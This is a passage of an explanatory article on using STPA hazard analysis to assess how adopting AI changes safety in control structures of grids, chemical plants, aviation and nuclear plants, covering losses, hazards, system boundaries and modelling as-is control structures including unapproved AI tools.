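# Using STPA to assess AI adoption in safety-critical control structures

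## Safety as a control problem, and the question AI adoption raises

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to find the ways a system could cause harm before it does. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and information that pass between them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind the method, reports that the aviation, defence and automotive industries use it widely. Because the description covers people and institutions as well as machines, STPA also suits the more recent problem of judging how safety changes when an organisation that runs a power grid, an airline or a chemical plant adopts artificial intelligence.

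Electricity supply is an ordinary example of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments. The American Public Power Association, reporting on a white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, quotes the corporation on the "tremendous amount of research and new solutions in the marketplace". *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Energy, covers use cases, consequences and benefits in transmission and distribution.

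An operator or regulator who reads such documents can be fairly sure that AI is coming, but not which products will be used. Before they know, they have to decide which permissions to restrict, which procedures to rewrite and what evidence to demand from vendors. To make those decisions, they need to know where in the organisation AI could affect safety, even though there is no particular model to test yet.

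### Accidents in which nothing fails

Most older hazard analysis techniques start from failures. The analyst divides the system into components, estimates how likely each one is to fail, and combines the estimates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions this approach requires. The components must operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system. Feedback loops and other indirect interactions must not affect them, and the analyst must be able to examine their interactions pair by pair. Older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough, but systems full of software and people do not. Software and people also don't go wrong at random in the way a failure probability requires.

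*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) illustrates the difficulty with an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and held its settings. By coincidence, the catalyst was already in the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the water flow, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

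Every component in this plant, including the software, worked as specified, and more reliable components would not have prevented the release. The specification failed in a sense, but a specification has no failure rate, and the software would have passed a test against its requirements. The plant lacked a rule about a combination of events: water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

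Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint, and she based her general theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), on this concept. In STAMP, an accident is a case of inadequate control, in which some behaviour broke a safety constraint that nothing in the system's design, operation or management enforced. Component failure is one of several ways this can happen. The term "control" is broad and includes an interlock that keeps a door shut, a maintenance procedure, a training requirement, an inspection regime and a law.

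The breadth matters because accidents often have causes at levels of the control structure far above the machinery. In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Ethylbenzene, a liquid, reacted with catalyst pellets that everyone believed to be inert to it, and an automatic system that closed to keep liquid out of the flare also trapped the gas from the reaction. The protection devices worked as designed. Leveson traces the loss to higher levels as well. The composition of the catalyst had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original tests. Managers assigned operators to the start-up who lacked the qualifications required by the site's own safety report. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. An assessment of AI that looked only at the equipment and the control room would miss these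 higher levels, and AI could be used at any of them, for instance to draft work instructions or sort incident reports.

STAMP also redefines risk. Engineers commonly define it by the probability and severity of failures, whereas Leveson defines it by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints. Her definition doesn't produce a number, which is a drawback for an organisation with a numerical risk target. This matters less for a technology that nobody has chosen yet, because there are no failure rates to put into the older calculation, while the controls that the technology might strengthen or weaken already exist and an analyst can examine them.

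### Once round a control loop

The basic unit in STAMP is the feedback control loop, such as a thermostat controlling the temperature of a room. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains the loop using the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines at the moment of landing.

The controller was the onboard computer. A controller is anything that makes decisions and issues commands, so a person or an organisation can also be one. It has a process model, which is its information about the current state of whatever it controls. When the controller is a person, engineers call this a mental model. The controller uses a decision rule, which the *STPA Handbook* calls a control algorithm, to select a control action that suits that state. The lander's rule was to shut down the engines once the spacecraft was on the ground. The control action was the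 shutdown command, and the controlled process, which is what the command acts on, was the spacecraft with its engines. Feedback carries information about the process back to the controller, and on the lander it came from sensors in the landing legs.

When the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, and the sensors sent a brief touchdown signal. The process model then wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. Following its decision rule, the controller issued the command about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander fell. Thomas points out that each part met its specification. One can see the fault only by tracing the information around the whole control loop, from the false signal to the false process model to a command that would have been correct on the ground.

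Leveson uses four conditions from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby that any controller must meet. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. The lander's computer did not meet the last condition. The conditions are useful for thinking about AI because a new tool can change one without changing the others. For example, software that filters alarms leaves an operator's authority intact but changes how the operator finds out what state the system is in.

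People who supervise automation need a model of the automation as well as a model of the process. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali in Colombia when a pilot typed the letter R into the flight management computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by that letter, but the computer's database used it for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The pilots had a workable idea of where they wanted to go but misunderstood how the computer labelled waypoints. Leveson expects AI in process control to make such problems worse. She gives the prediction one sentence and no data, so it deserves only modest weight, but the mechanism is plain enough, because an operator who supervises a learned system has to understand that system as well as the process.

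Leveson argues that a decision aid controls a process indirectly because it supplies information to the person who issues the commands, so errors in it can lead to accidents. She therefore rejects suppliers' long-standing argument that such software is not safety-critical because it only advises. The recommendation tools that ERCOT describes fit this pattern. A human operator still gives the order, but the recommendation shapes what the operator believes about the grid and which order seems right. The operator may overrule the recommendation, but an analyst should find out how often this happens under time pressure in each control room.

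### The method and its four steps

STPA is a procedure for identifying possible accidents before they happen, based on STAMP, a theory of how accidents occur. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which presents the theory, circulated as a working paper in MIT's Engineering Systems Division before *Safety Science* published it in April 2004. Leveson's book-length account, *Engineering a Safer World* (MIT Press, 2012), updates ideas that aerospace engineers pioneered in the 1950s under the name System Safety. The 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas is the standard practical guide to STPA and leaves most of the theory to the earlier works.

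The handbook divides the analysis into four steps. In step 1, stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a blackout, and the analysts identify the hazards, which are system states that would lead to those losses in worst-case conditions. In step 2, the analysts build the control structure, a hierarchical model of all the control loops in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In step 3, they identify the circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. In step 4, they write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could be sent but have no effect. Because steps 1 and 2 only describe the system and what is at stake in it, an organisation can carry them out on itself as it works today, without a proposal to adopt AI.

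### Assessing a model, a product or an adoption

Suppose a grid operator is considering software that recommends what to do when a transmission line is overloaded. People who ask whether the software is safe could mean at least three different things.

They could be asking how well the model performs. Engineers would run it on past or simulated overloads and count how often it made a good recommendation. The result is useful, but it is closer to a measure of reliability than of safety. Leveson illustrates the difference with a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can establish the valve's reliability, meaning the probability that it will behave as specified under given conditions. But "the safety of the valve" has no meaning until one knows what the valve connects to, and a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Similarly, a test score for the overload software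 does not show whether the operator has time to check a recommendation, or whether anyone else in the control room is acting on different information.

They could also be asking whether a particular AI product, with its safeguards and intended use, is safe. Much of the recent work applying STPA to AI is of this type. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try the method on one threat at a time, with one or two analysts who collect details from people who know the system's design and deployment in depth. This approach requires an existing design. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards, one of which is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Analysts can check for this mismatch only once there is a deployed model.

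Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, come nearer to what an adopting organisation needs. They sketch several positions that AI can occupy in a control loop, including as part of the controlled process, as an automated controller, or as an assistant to a human controller. Their detailed analysis covers only AI inside the controlled process, under a human controller. They explicitly leave out the other two, which are the arrangements a control room is most likely to encounter.

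The remaining question about adoption is which commands, which feedback and whose decisions would change if an AI system took over recommending responses to overloads. The following sections describe a method for answering it. The method does not require a specific AI product, because a control structure records functions. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label a controller by its role, such as "Autobrake Controller", and not by its hardware, such as "Single Board Computer". They also consider STPA most efficient when it begins before detailed design decisions have been made.

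Analysts first carry out steps 1 and 2 on the organisation as it stands, including any automation and AI it already uses. They sort the possible uses of AI into classes according to the job each would do in a control loop. They then compare each class with the control structure and mark where it could alter a control action, a feedback path or a decision. Steps 3 and 4 concentrate on the marked places. The first two steps come straight from the handbook, and sorting AI by its position in the loop has a precedent in Barrett and colleagues. The systematic comparison of AI classes with the control structure draws on several sources. There appears to be no standard text for it, and it has been used far less than STPA.

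The case for analysing AI adoption before there is a specific product is that an organisation's options narrow while it waits. Leveson notes that accidents usually follow a change of some kind, that companies often skip or weaken their own procedures for reviewing changes, and that analysing a finished design leaves fewer ways to remove a problem. By the time the utility signs a contract for specific overload software, it may already have decided how many operators to keep on shift and which displays they will have. The argument for waiting is that a real product has error rates, an interface and known limits, and an early analysis will miss hazards that depend on these details.

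## Defining losses, hazards and the system boundary before AI is considered

In step 1 of STPA, an organisation decides what it counts as harm and which people and equipment the analysis covers. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, identifying hazards is usually not difficult, and most of the effort and mistakes come in later steps. An analysis of AI adoption needs more care at this point, because analysts who write the hazards with a particular tool in mind, or draw the boundary too tightly, will miss possible effects of AI in every step that follows.

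### Losses, and who chooses them

A loss involves something stakeholders value and can be anything they find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each values or wants from the system, and turning each answer into a loss. A loss should not name a component or a cause, so "human error" and "brake failure" do not belong on the list. A loss may depend on conditions outside the designers' control. Analysts number the losses because they trace every later result to at least one of them. An organisation can then rank findings by the losses they could lead to.

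For the chemical plant whose computer left the cooling water at a low rate, the list might be:

- L-1: Death or injury to people on or near the site
- L-2: Pollution of the surrounding area
- L-3: Loss of production

Analysts run this exercise but should not choose the losses themselves. In her chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson leaves the choice to whoever is responsible for it, because it commits money and effort. Governments usually decide for nuclear weapons, and national or international associations often decide for commercial aviation. Elsewhere, a single company or its insurers may decide. When the analysis covers an organisation and not just a machine, *Engineering a Safer World* also calls for approval from management, the wider workforce and any regulator. This matters for AI adoption because the department that wants to buy a tool has an interest in a list of losses on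 which the tool will do well.

These groups will not always agree, and participants in the Dutch municipal mapping study described in the next section named different hazards. The STPA guides give no procedure for recording disagreement, but they contain practices that an organisation can combine. For a robot that was to service the Space Shuttle's thermal tiles, *Engineering a Safer World* sorts the losses into three levels, from the loss of the orbiter and its crew down to minor injuries and damage to the robot. With levels like these, people who disagree about a loss can keep it on the list and argue about its rank. The book also gives written reasons for unusual losses. Its list for a mission to an icy moon explains how a later mission might mistake organisms from Earth for native life. Leveson and Thomas add that analysts should document any loss they deliberately exclude. For each disputed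 loss, an organisation could record who proposed it, what rank it has and why, and, if it was excluded, who made that decision. Without this record, the analysis would not show findings that lead only to an excluded loss.

Nearly every list of losses includes deaths and injuries, but deciding whether to add an interruption of service is harder. The drug-safety example in *Engineering a Safer World* suggests adding it when people depend on the service. Most engineered systems are safe when they do nothing, as a missile is when nobody launches it. But a patient who does not receive a necessary drug may die, so the book counts both harmful treatment and missing treatment as losses. People also depend on electricity, and a later section sets out the losses for a transmission control room. If the plant above left L-3 off its list, an AI tool that stopped the process at the slightest doubt would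 look like a pure improvement.

Loss of accountability is less clearly a loss in its own right. Leveson treats accountability as part of the control loop, alongside a manager's responsibilities and authority, and considers feedback one way to implement it. On this view, a decision for which nobody answers is a weakness in control that could lead to an injury or a release. Analysts will find that weakness when they model the control structure, so listing it as a loss too would count it twice. Loss of accountability should be listed separately when a stakeholder values accountability for its own sake. For example, a public body may have a duty to tell a citizen who made a decision and why, even if the decision caused no physical harm.

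### Where to draw the boundary

A system is a set of components that act together towards a common goal, and the analyst chooses its boundary. In the STPA Handbook, Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. The designers of a plant can prevent a toxic release, but they cannot control the wind that carries it towards a town, so the release is a hazard and the wind is part of the environment. In one application of STPA, VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, sets the scope and boundary before defining the losses. The handbook defines the losses first, which is probably better for an adoption analysis, because people who start with the boundary may draw it round whatever their own department runs and then list only the losses that could occur there.

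A wider boundary lets analysts consider more hazards and more ways of preventing them. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a local government can use zoning to keep homes away from a chemical plant, which the plant's designers cannot do. A narrow boundary can also make safety more expensive. Changing the launch procedures might remove a hazard from a spacecraft launch, but engineers who consider only the spacecraft will have to deal with that hazard in its design.

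A narrow boundary can also cause analysts to miss uses of AI. In the overlay, they later compare possible AI uses with the control structure, so they can find AI only in the places they have modelled. Suppose they draw the boundary around the plant's control room. A maintenance contractor may use AI to decide which relief valves to test first, the training department may use it to write start-up exercises, and the regulator may use it to choose which safety reports an inspector reads. Each of these uses could affect whether the plant keeps its reactor under control, but the analysis would include none of them.

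The explosion at Moerdijk shows how much can depend on such places, although AI played no part in Leveson's account of it. The operators wrote the start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and safety engineers never reviewed them. The instructions left out the nitrogen flow, which both operators and designers thought was not critical. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants, yet Moerdijk's hazard analysts believed that the catalyst would not react.

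The guides do not offer a test for which parties to include in an analysis of AI adoption, but one can be built from their definitions. A party belongs inside the system boundary if a change in how it does its work could lead the plant to break a safety constraint, such as keeping the reactor cool, even while everyone already inside the boundary carried on as usual.

The maintenance contractor belongs inside the system boundary, unlike the company that runs the canteen, because a valve the contractor fails to test may not open when the operators need it. The weather stays in the environment, but a forecasting service belongs inside if the operators rely on its figures, even if it issues no commands. The Eclipse Foundation similarly notes in its guidance on applying STPA to software that it can be useful to consider elements that are neither controllers nor controlled processes.

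The regulator also belongs inside the system boundary, even though the plant has no authority over it. This stretches the advice that the boundary should include what the designers can control, but Leveson and Thomas model the wider control structure of regulated industries to identify the external requirements on a system. For each party, analysts should record who can change what it does. A plant can require a contractor to disclose its use of AI, but it can only ask the regulator to do so.

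A wide boundary does not have to make the model unmanageable. *An STPA Primer* describes a research project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which the analysts intended to apply STPA only to a nuclear plant's safety system. They first modelled the entire plant as a coarse control structure to find indirect interactions between the safety system and the rest of the plant, and then modelled the safety system in more detail. An organisation adopting AI can likewise represent a contractor as a single box until there is a reason to model its internal structure.

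### Writing the hazards

In the format that Leveson and Thomas use, a hazard statement contains the system, the unsafe condition and a link to the losses. A correct statement for the chemical plant would be:

- H-1: The plant releases toxic chemicals (L-1, L-2, L-3)

A chemical release from the plant meets three requirements for a hazard. It is a state of the whole system rather than of one component. It leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, even if the chemicals would disperse harmlessly on most days. It is also a state the plant should never be in. "Aircraft in flight" would fail this last requirement, because an airline has to fly its aircraft.

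A faulty hazard statement would be "The computer leaves the cooling water at a low rate." This happened in the accident, but the statement names a component and describes a cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas reject "operator is distracted" for the same reason. *An STPA Primer* includes an exercise on this reactor and warns against mentioning the software or the condenser. Engineers who start from a hazard about the condenser may only try to improve the condenser, when there could be better ways to control the temperature without one.

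Hazard statements should also avoid words such as "unsafe" and "accidental", because the list is meant to specify what "unsafe" means. This rule is harder to follow for organisations than for machines. *Engineering a Safer World*, published six years before the handbook, lists "The public is exposed to an unsafe drug" among its drug-safety hazards and gives "Poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss" as the hazard for NASA's management structure. Both would need rewriting under the handbook's rule, since neither specifies the condition to prevent.

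Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to see in a long list. Analysts who need more detail can divide a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what they would have to control to prevent it. If the hazard is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, they would have to control deceleration, acceleration and steering.

### Turning hazards into constraints

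To obtain a system-level constraint, analysts invert the hazard. They can also write a constraint for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For the chemical plant, these would be:

- SC-1: The plant must not release toxic chemicals (H-1)
- SC-2: If the plant releases toxic chemicals, it must detect the release and limit people's exposure to it (H-1)

A constraint should not specify a solution, because this could rule out better ones. "The plant must install an AI leak detector" breaks this rule, and so does "An operator must watch for leaks."

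Constraints can conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of train doors, which must open only when the train has stopped at a platform but must also let passengers escape between stations in an emergency. The book advises designers to find such conflicts early, while they still have choices. An organisation already in operation will usually have a working compromise, perhaps an informal one. Analysts should write it down, because an AI tool could upset it by enforcing one constraint more strictly than staff do.

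### Why the hazards do not mention AI

"The AI gives a wrong answer" has the same fault as the statement about the computer and the cooling water. It names a component, and whether a wrong answer leads to a hazard depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The wrong answer is a possible cause, so analysts should examine it in steps 3 and 4. Leveson and Thomas's rules for hazards do not mention AI, but they apply to it unchanged.

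A hazard defined in terms of wrong answers would also miss accidents in which the answers were right. In July 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to climb and the other to descend, while TCAS, the automatic collision avoidance system on board, gave each crew the opposite instruction. *An STPA Primer* explains that either pair of instructions would have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. One crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. Analysts looking for "TCAS gives a wrong instruction" would have found no fault with its instructions. The hazard "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" covers the accident without assuming that either the air traffic controller or TCAS was wrong.

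Defining hazards without mentioning AI also lets an organisation fairly compare how well it controls its plant now with how well it would with AI. The hazard "The plant releases toxic chemicals" applies to the plant as it is, to the plant with AI, and to the plant after the vendor replaces the model. If the hazard were instead "The AI gives a wrong answer", a plant without AI could not have it, so any proposal to adopt AI would appear to add danger. The analysis would not show that tired operators already miss leaks that a tool might catch. A vendor could also demonstrate a low error rate and claim to have controlled the hazard.

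*Engineering a Safer World* contains an apparent counterexample to the rule that hazards should not name components. Every hazard considered in the design of TCAS names TCAS, including that it contributes to a near collision and that it interferes with ground-based air traffic control. The engineers using this list were designing TCAS and were responsible for its side effects. The book gives air traffic control a separate list, whose first hazard is that controlled aircraft violate minimum separation standards. An AI vendor could reasonably write a list like the one for TCAS, but an organisation that has not chosen a product has no component to name.

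One drawback of AI-neutral wording is that the list doesn't remind engineers to consider the new technology, whereas the TCAS list does remind them to consider interference with other equipment. AI could also bring about a state that nobody thought to include, for example if staff paste confidential plant data into an outside service. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise the hazards as later steps uncover new ones, so this one can be added and linked to a loss of sensitive information. The analysts should word it so that it would still make sense if a person or ordinary software were responsible, such as "Confidential plant data leaves the organisation's control." They should then check the current plant for the same hazard, since staff may already be emailing the data to contractors.

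## Modelling the control structure as it stands

After agreeing the losses, hazards and constraints, analysts work out in step 2 who enforces the constraints, which commands they use and what information they act on, and record this as a control structure. Engineers designing a new system can add a command or a feedback path wherever the design needs one, but an organisation considering AI has to describe the structure it already has, including where something necessary is missing.

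### From responsibilities to commands and feedback

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with a coarse diagram and add detail gradually. Their aviation example groups two or three pilots into a single controller, the flight crew. The crew commands the aircraft's automation, which controls the physical aircraft. The chemical plant whose reactor overheated would need only five boxes at first: the regulator, the plant's management, the operators, the control computer, and the reactor with its valves. Each of the middle three is both a controller and a controlled process, because it commands the box below and takes commands from the box above.

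Next, the analysts give each controller its responsibilities by asking what it must do for the whole structure to enforce the safety constraints. For an airliner's wheel brakes, Leveson and Thomas make the brake control unit responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, and the flight crew responsible for monitoring the braking and disabling the unit if it malfunctions. The analysts then derive each controller's control actions from its responsibilities. For example, the flight crew needs a command to switch off the brake control unit.

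Identifying the feedback takes one more step, because it depends on what information each controller needs. The unit must detect skidding to pulse the brakes at the right moment, and it can do so from the wheel speeds. The crew must know when the unit is malfunctioning to decide whether to disable it, so the unit has to report its faults to them.

For the chemical plant, the constraint that it must not release toxic chemicals (SC-1) might lead to the following entries.

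| Controller | Responsibility | Control action | What it must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Make the plant correct weak safety controls | Permits and improvement orders | Whether the controls work in practice | Inspection findings, incident reports |
| Management | Provide qualified operators and reviewed start-up instructions | Shift assignments, written instructions | Whether operators can follow the instructions | Operators' reports, training records |
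| Operators | Stop the batch if the computer does not keep the reactor cool | Stop the batch | Whether the reactor is overheating | Reactor temperature, water flow rate |
| Control computer | Keep water flowing whenever catalyst flows | Open and close both valves | Whether water is flowing | Water flow rate |

These entries show what the plant needs, so an analyst can use them as a checklist on an existing site. If the operators have no display of the water flow rate, the analyst should leave that feedback out of the as-is control structure and record the gap. Drawing the arrow because the operators ought to have the information would hide a weakness that an AI tool might later repair or make worse.

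The analysts then refine the diagram one level at a time. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, starts with a single control loop in which engineers look after an online service. The engineers are responsible for keeping the service responding within a target time, and one of their control actions is to return it to its previous version. Their decision rule is to do this if the service produces errors and the errors coincide with the release of a new version. The rule depends on two beliefs, so the engineers need feedback about the errors and the timing of the release. A more detailed version of the diagram adds a second controller, a rollout manager, which also handles changes of version. With both controllers in the diagram, an analyst has reason to ask whether the engineers and the rollout manager have the same information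 about the errors.

At the chemical plant, the management box might be split into a plant manager, a maintenance department and a training department, and the regulator into an office that writes rules and inspectors who visit sites. Every responsibility of the old box has to pass to one of the new ones. This sometimes exposes a responsibility that nobody holds. In an example engineering company that Leveson and Thomas describe, four controllers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects among themselves, but the company has not made any of them responsible for this.

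### How to read the diagram

For Leveson and Thomas, the arrows in a control structure represent information that one party can send to another, not the wiring that carries it. An arrow labelled "reactor temperature" describes what operators learn, whether they read it on a screen or hear it over the radio.

A control structure can look like an organisation chart, but its vertical axis shows control and authority over a process rather than who reports to whom within one employer. Control and authority often cross the boundaries between employers. Air traffic controllers, for example, do not employ pilots, but they manage the airspace and issue clearances that pilots must generally follow. An airline's organisation chart would leave out both the air traffic controllers and the autopilot.

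Analysts can find it hard to decide which of two parties controls the other. Leveson and Thomas associate control with purposeful decisions towards a goal, and usually with supervision of the party below. Being able to make someone act is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but Leveson and Thomas treat the declaration as feedback, because the pilot has no authority over air traffic control and does not manage the airspace.

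Beginners in STPA are told that confusing a control action with feedback usually makes little difference, because a later step will find the same problem by another route. This is less reassuring for an analysis of AI adoption, because the overlay compares each AI use class with a particular kind of place in the control loop. An analyst who labels an instruction as feedback could compare it with the wrong class, so doubtful arrows are worth settling before the overlay begins.

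Finally, an arrow means only that a way of sending the command or feedback exists. The sender may send it late or not at all, and the receiver may ignore it, sometimes for good reason. If an analyst discovers that operators routinely skip an instruction, the arrow should stay in the diagram with a note beside it, because deleting it would hide the fact that management believes it is controlling something it does not control.

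### Documented and actual practice

*Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed example of practice departing from procedure. The study, for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, examined how maintenance work at a nuclear plant accidentally started an emergency diesel generator, which powers the reactor's safety equipment when the normal supply fails. The researchers used Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), which applies the theory behind STPA to past events.

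The job was to run new cables into several electrical cubicles. One of them, Cubicle 318, also contained a drawer that supplied voltage to relays in the plant's safety system. Interrupting that voltage would start the generator. The work was originally planned for an outage, when an accidental start would have carried less risk. About 700 working days into the project, managers decided to do it while the plant was running, although the final design was 127 days from completion. An engineer had inspected the site on day 510, but a cover over the back of the cubicle blocked the view. Nobody repeated the inspection after the change of plan.

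The job then went through a long series of checks. The procedure required the craft workers to inspect the site, but a contractor's foreman inspected it without any of the subcontractor's workers who would install the cables. A planner prepared the safety clearance, which specified the equipment to isolate. The clearance was independently reviewed, and a senior reactor operator verified it. When the project fell behind schedule, the shift manager stopped the work, which resumed after three meetings about the delay. Nobody identified the danger of opening the drawer. On day 1,061 the crew saw a sign on the cubicle telling them not to open it, but they also saw the number 318 on the list of isolated fuses and concluded that it was safe. The number referred to a fuse in a different cubicle. They opened the drawer, the generator started, and the reactor shut down.

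The controllers all lacked the same piece of information, and Joe and colleagues suggest that each assumed someone else would take charge. An analyst who worked only from the procedures would instead have drawn several controllers checking each other's work. An accurate as-is control structure would also show that the group that moved the job to a running plant had no feedback path for telling the designers to reconsider it.

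The account has limits as evidence. The researchers relied on published material, inferred some of what they could not verify, and used dashed lines for parts of the control structure that the record only implied. They acknowledge that they could identify weak areas but did not always have enough detail to recommend a specific remedy. They also knew the outcome, which makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. CAST is supposed to counter this by having analysts ask why each action seemed reasonable to the person who took it.

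The relays in the incident had nothing to do with the cable work and mattered only because they were in the same cubicle. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure does not usually show physical proximity, such as the route by which a fire could spread. An organisation therefore also needs its site plans and other safety analyses.

### Sources for an accurate description

Procedures and contracts are a good place to begin because they establish who has the authority to do what, but they are poor evidence of what people do on a night shift. Logs are better evidence of what happened and in what order, but they seldom include telephone calls or the reasons for decisions. They may also be spread across more than one system. The nuclear plant was moving from one work management system to another during the cable project, and Joe and colleagues found some indication that splitting the records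 between the two caused confusion. An analyst who consulted only one system would have had an incomplete history.

Incident reports often describe ordinary work in more detail than any other document, because investigators have to reconstruct what people normally do. However, they cover only jobs that went wrong, so a workaround that staff use every day without trouble may never appear in one.

Interviews fill many of these gaps. When Leveson and Thomas study an organisation, they explain their goals, promise anonymity, ask simple questions and let the interviewee steer the conversation. They recommend speaking to managers and engineers, and to customers where possible. In the companies they have studied, people commonly describe project managers who skip review points to stay on schedule, and feedback that arrives but has no effect. These are general impressions from confidential work, with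 no figures for how often each problem occurs, but they help in choosing questions. An interviewer at the chemical plant could ask which start-up checks people drop when a batch is late.

An analyst can combine the sources by following a single job from beginning to end. Joe and colleagues built a table of the events leading to the generator start, with columns for governance, design, safety clearance and the work itself, and another for questions that the record left open. An organisation can do the same for a routine job that went well, such as last week's reactor start-up. For each decision, the analyst notes who made it, what that person knew and where the information came from, then compares the answers with the procedure. Where they differ, operators may have found a safer way to do the job than the one in the manual, so a difference is not necessarily a fault.

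### Recording informal channels and missing feedback

Suppose the plant's operators always telephone an experienced maintenance technician before restarting the reactor, although no procedure mentions the call. Leveson and Thomas allow horizontal arrows for communication between controllers at the same level who do not control each other, and the call would normally fit there. But if the operators will not restart without the technician's agreement, the technician is in effect granting permission. The analyst should draw this as a control action and note that the technician has no formal authority to give it. The distinction could matter a great deal if someone later proposed an AI tool that answered the operators' questions directly, because the plant would lose an unrecognised check on restarts.

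It helps to record the evidence for each arrow. The dashed lines that Joe and colleagues used for implied parts of the structure can be extended into a simple set of labels:

- Documented: a procedure, contract or law provides for it
- Observed: an analyst has watched it happen or found it in a log
- Reported: someone described it in an interview
- Inferred: other evidence implies it
- Missing: a responsibility requires it, but the analyst looked and did not find it

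An arrow can have more than one label. A command that is documented but never observed, or observed but not documented, is worth checking again. Marking a feedback path as absent needs some care, because failing to find one after two interviews is weak evidence that it does not exist.

Some influences on a decision are hard to draw as commands or feedback. At the nuclear plant, a sense that the project was late affected many of the people who checked it, although nobody ordered them to overlook the drawer. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an MIT thesis on how the US Air Force tests new products, extends STPA's guidance on analysing controllers to cover social and organisational influences like this one. It also updates the criteria for what to include in the model and introduces Explicit-Influence Maps, a tool for understanding the organisation that also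 supports the hazard analysis.

An organisation assessing AI needs its own inclusion criteria, or its diagram will include everything that could sway a decision. It could adapt the boundary test from step 1. An influence belongs in the model if a change in it could lead a controller to break a safety constraint while the controller's formal instructions stayed the same. For example, a production bonus for the operators would pass this test.

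Montes also had to change an existing template. He took an example of an organisational control structure that Leveson had published and added a test stage between design and use in the field. He argues that testing deserves this attention because it is where a design is first exposed to real operation. Analysts who had copied the earlier example without checking it against the Air Force would have had no suitable place for the testers. Montes then applied STPA to a flight-test project, compared the results with those of the Air Force's traditional safety planning, and surveyed test professionals about the method's usefulness. Such a survey can show whether practitioners value the method, but checking the diagram's accuracy requires comparing it with how the work is done.

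### Existing automation and unapproved AI

The as-is control structure includes whatever automation the organisation already has. Software that issues commands, such as the reactor's control computer, is a controller and gets its own box. Software that only informs a person belongs on the path that carries information to that person. Software of this second kind, such as alarm filters and the spreadsheet a maintenance planner uses to rank jobs, is easy to overlook.

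An official inventory can give analysts a start. Some Dutch municipalities publish registers of the algorithms they use, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one that listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. But such an inventory contains only what the organisation has declared, and it may be out of date. Participants in the study asked whether the risk assessments for one system still applied to the version then in use. For each existing tool, analysts should therefore record the version, who can change it, and when it was last assessed.

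AI tools that staff use without approval will be missing from an organisation's AI inventory. An operator might paste the shift log into a public chatbot to produce a handover note, or a maintenance planner might ask one to summarise inspection reports on relief valves. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas dates from 2018, before chatbots were common at work. Analysts therefore have to assemble a procedure for finding and recording these tools from its general advice about interviews, feedback and modelling a system as it exists.

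Unapproved tools belong in the baseline because they already affect control. If the analysts leave out the chatbot that operators already use for handover notes, an approved handover tool will look like the first use of AI in the handover. The choice is actually between two AI tools, or between an AI tool and a return to writing the notes without AI. Banning the chatbot would also change the control structure, and operators who have relied on it for a year might write worse notes for a while.

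Direct questions are unlikely to uncover all of this use. Staff may fear punishment, and some will not think of a summary button in their email program as AI. Asking about the task works better, for example "How did you write last night's handover note?", and someone other than the person's manager should ask. Network logs can show that people visited an AI service but not why, and they miss personal phones.

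An analyst who has promised anonymity may learn of a practice dangerous enough to need action that day. On a shift of three operators, reporting the practice may identify the interviewee. The organisation should decide before the interviews what analysts must pass on and to whom, and the analysts should tell the interviewees. Some people will say less as a result, but that is better than breaking the promise.

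For each tool they find, analysts can record:

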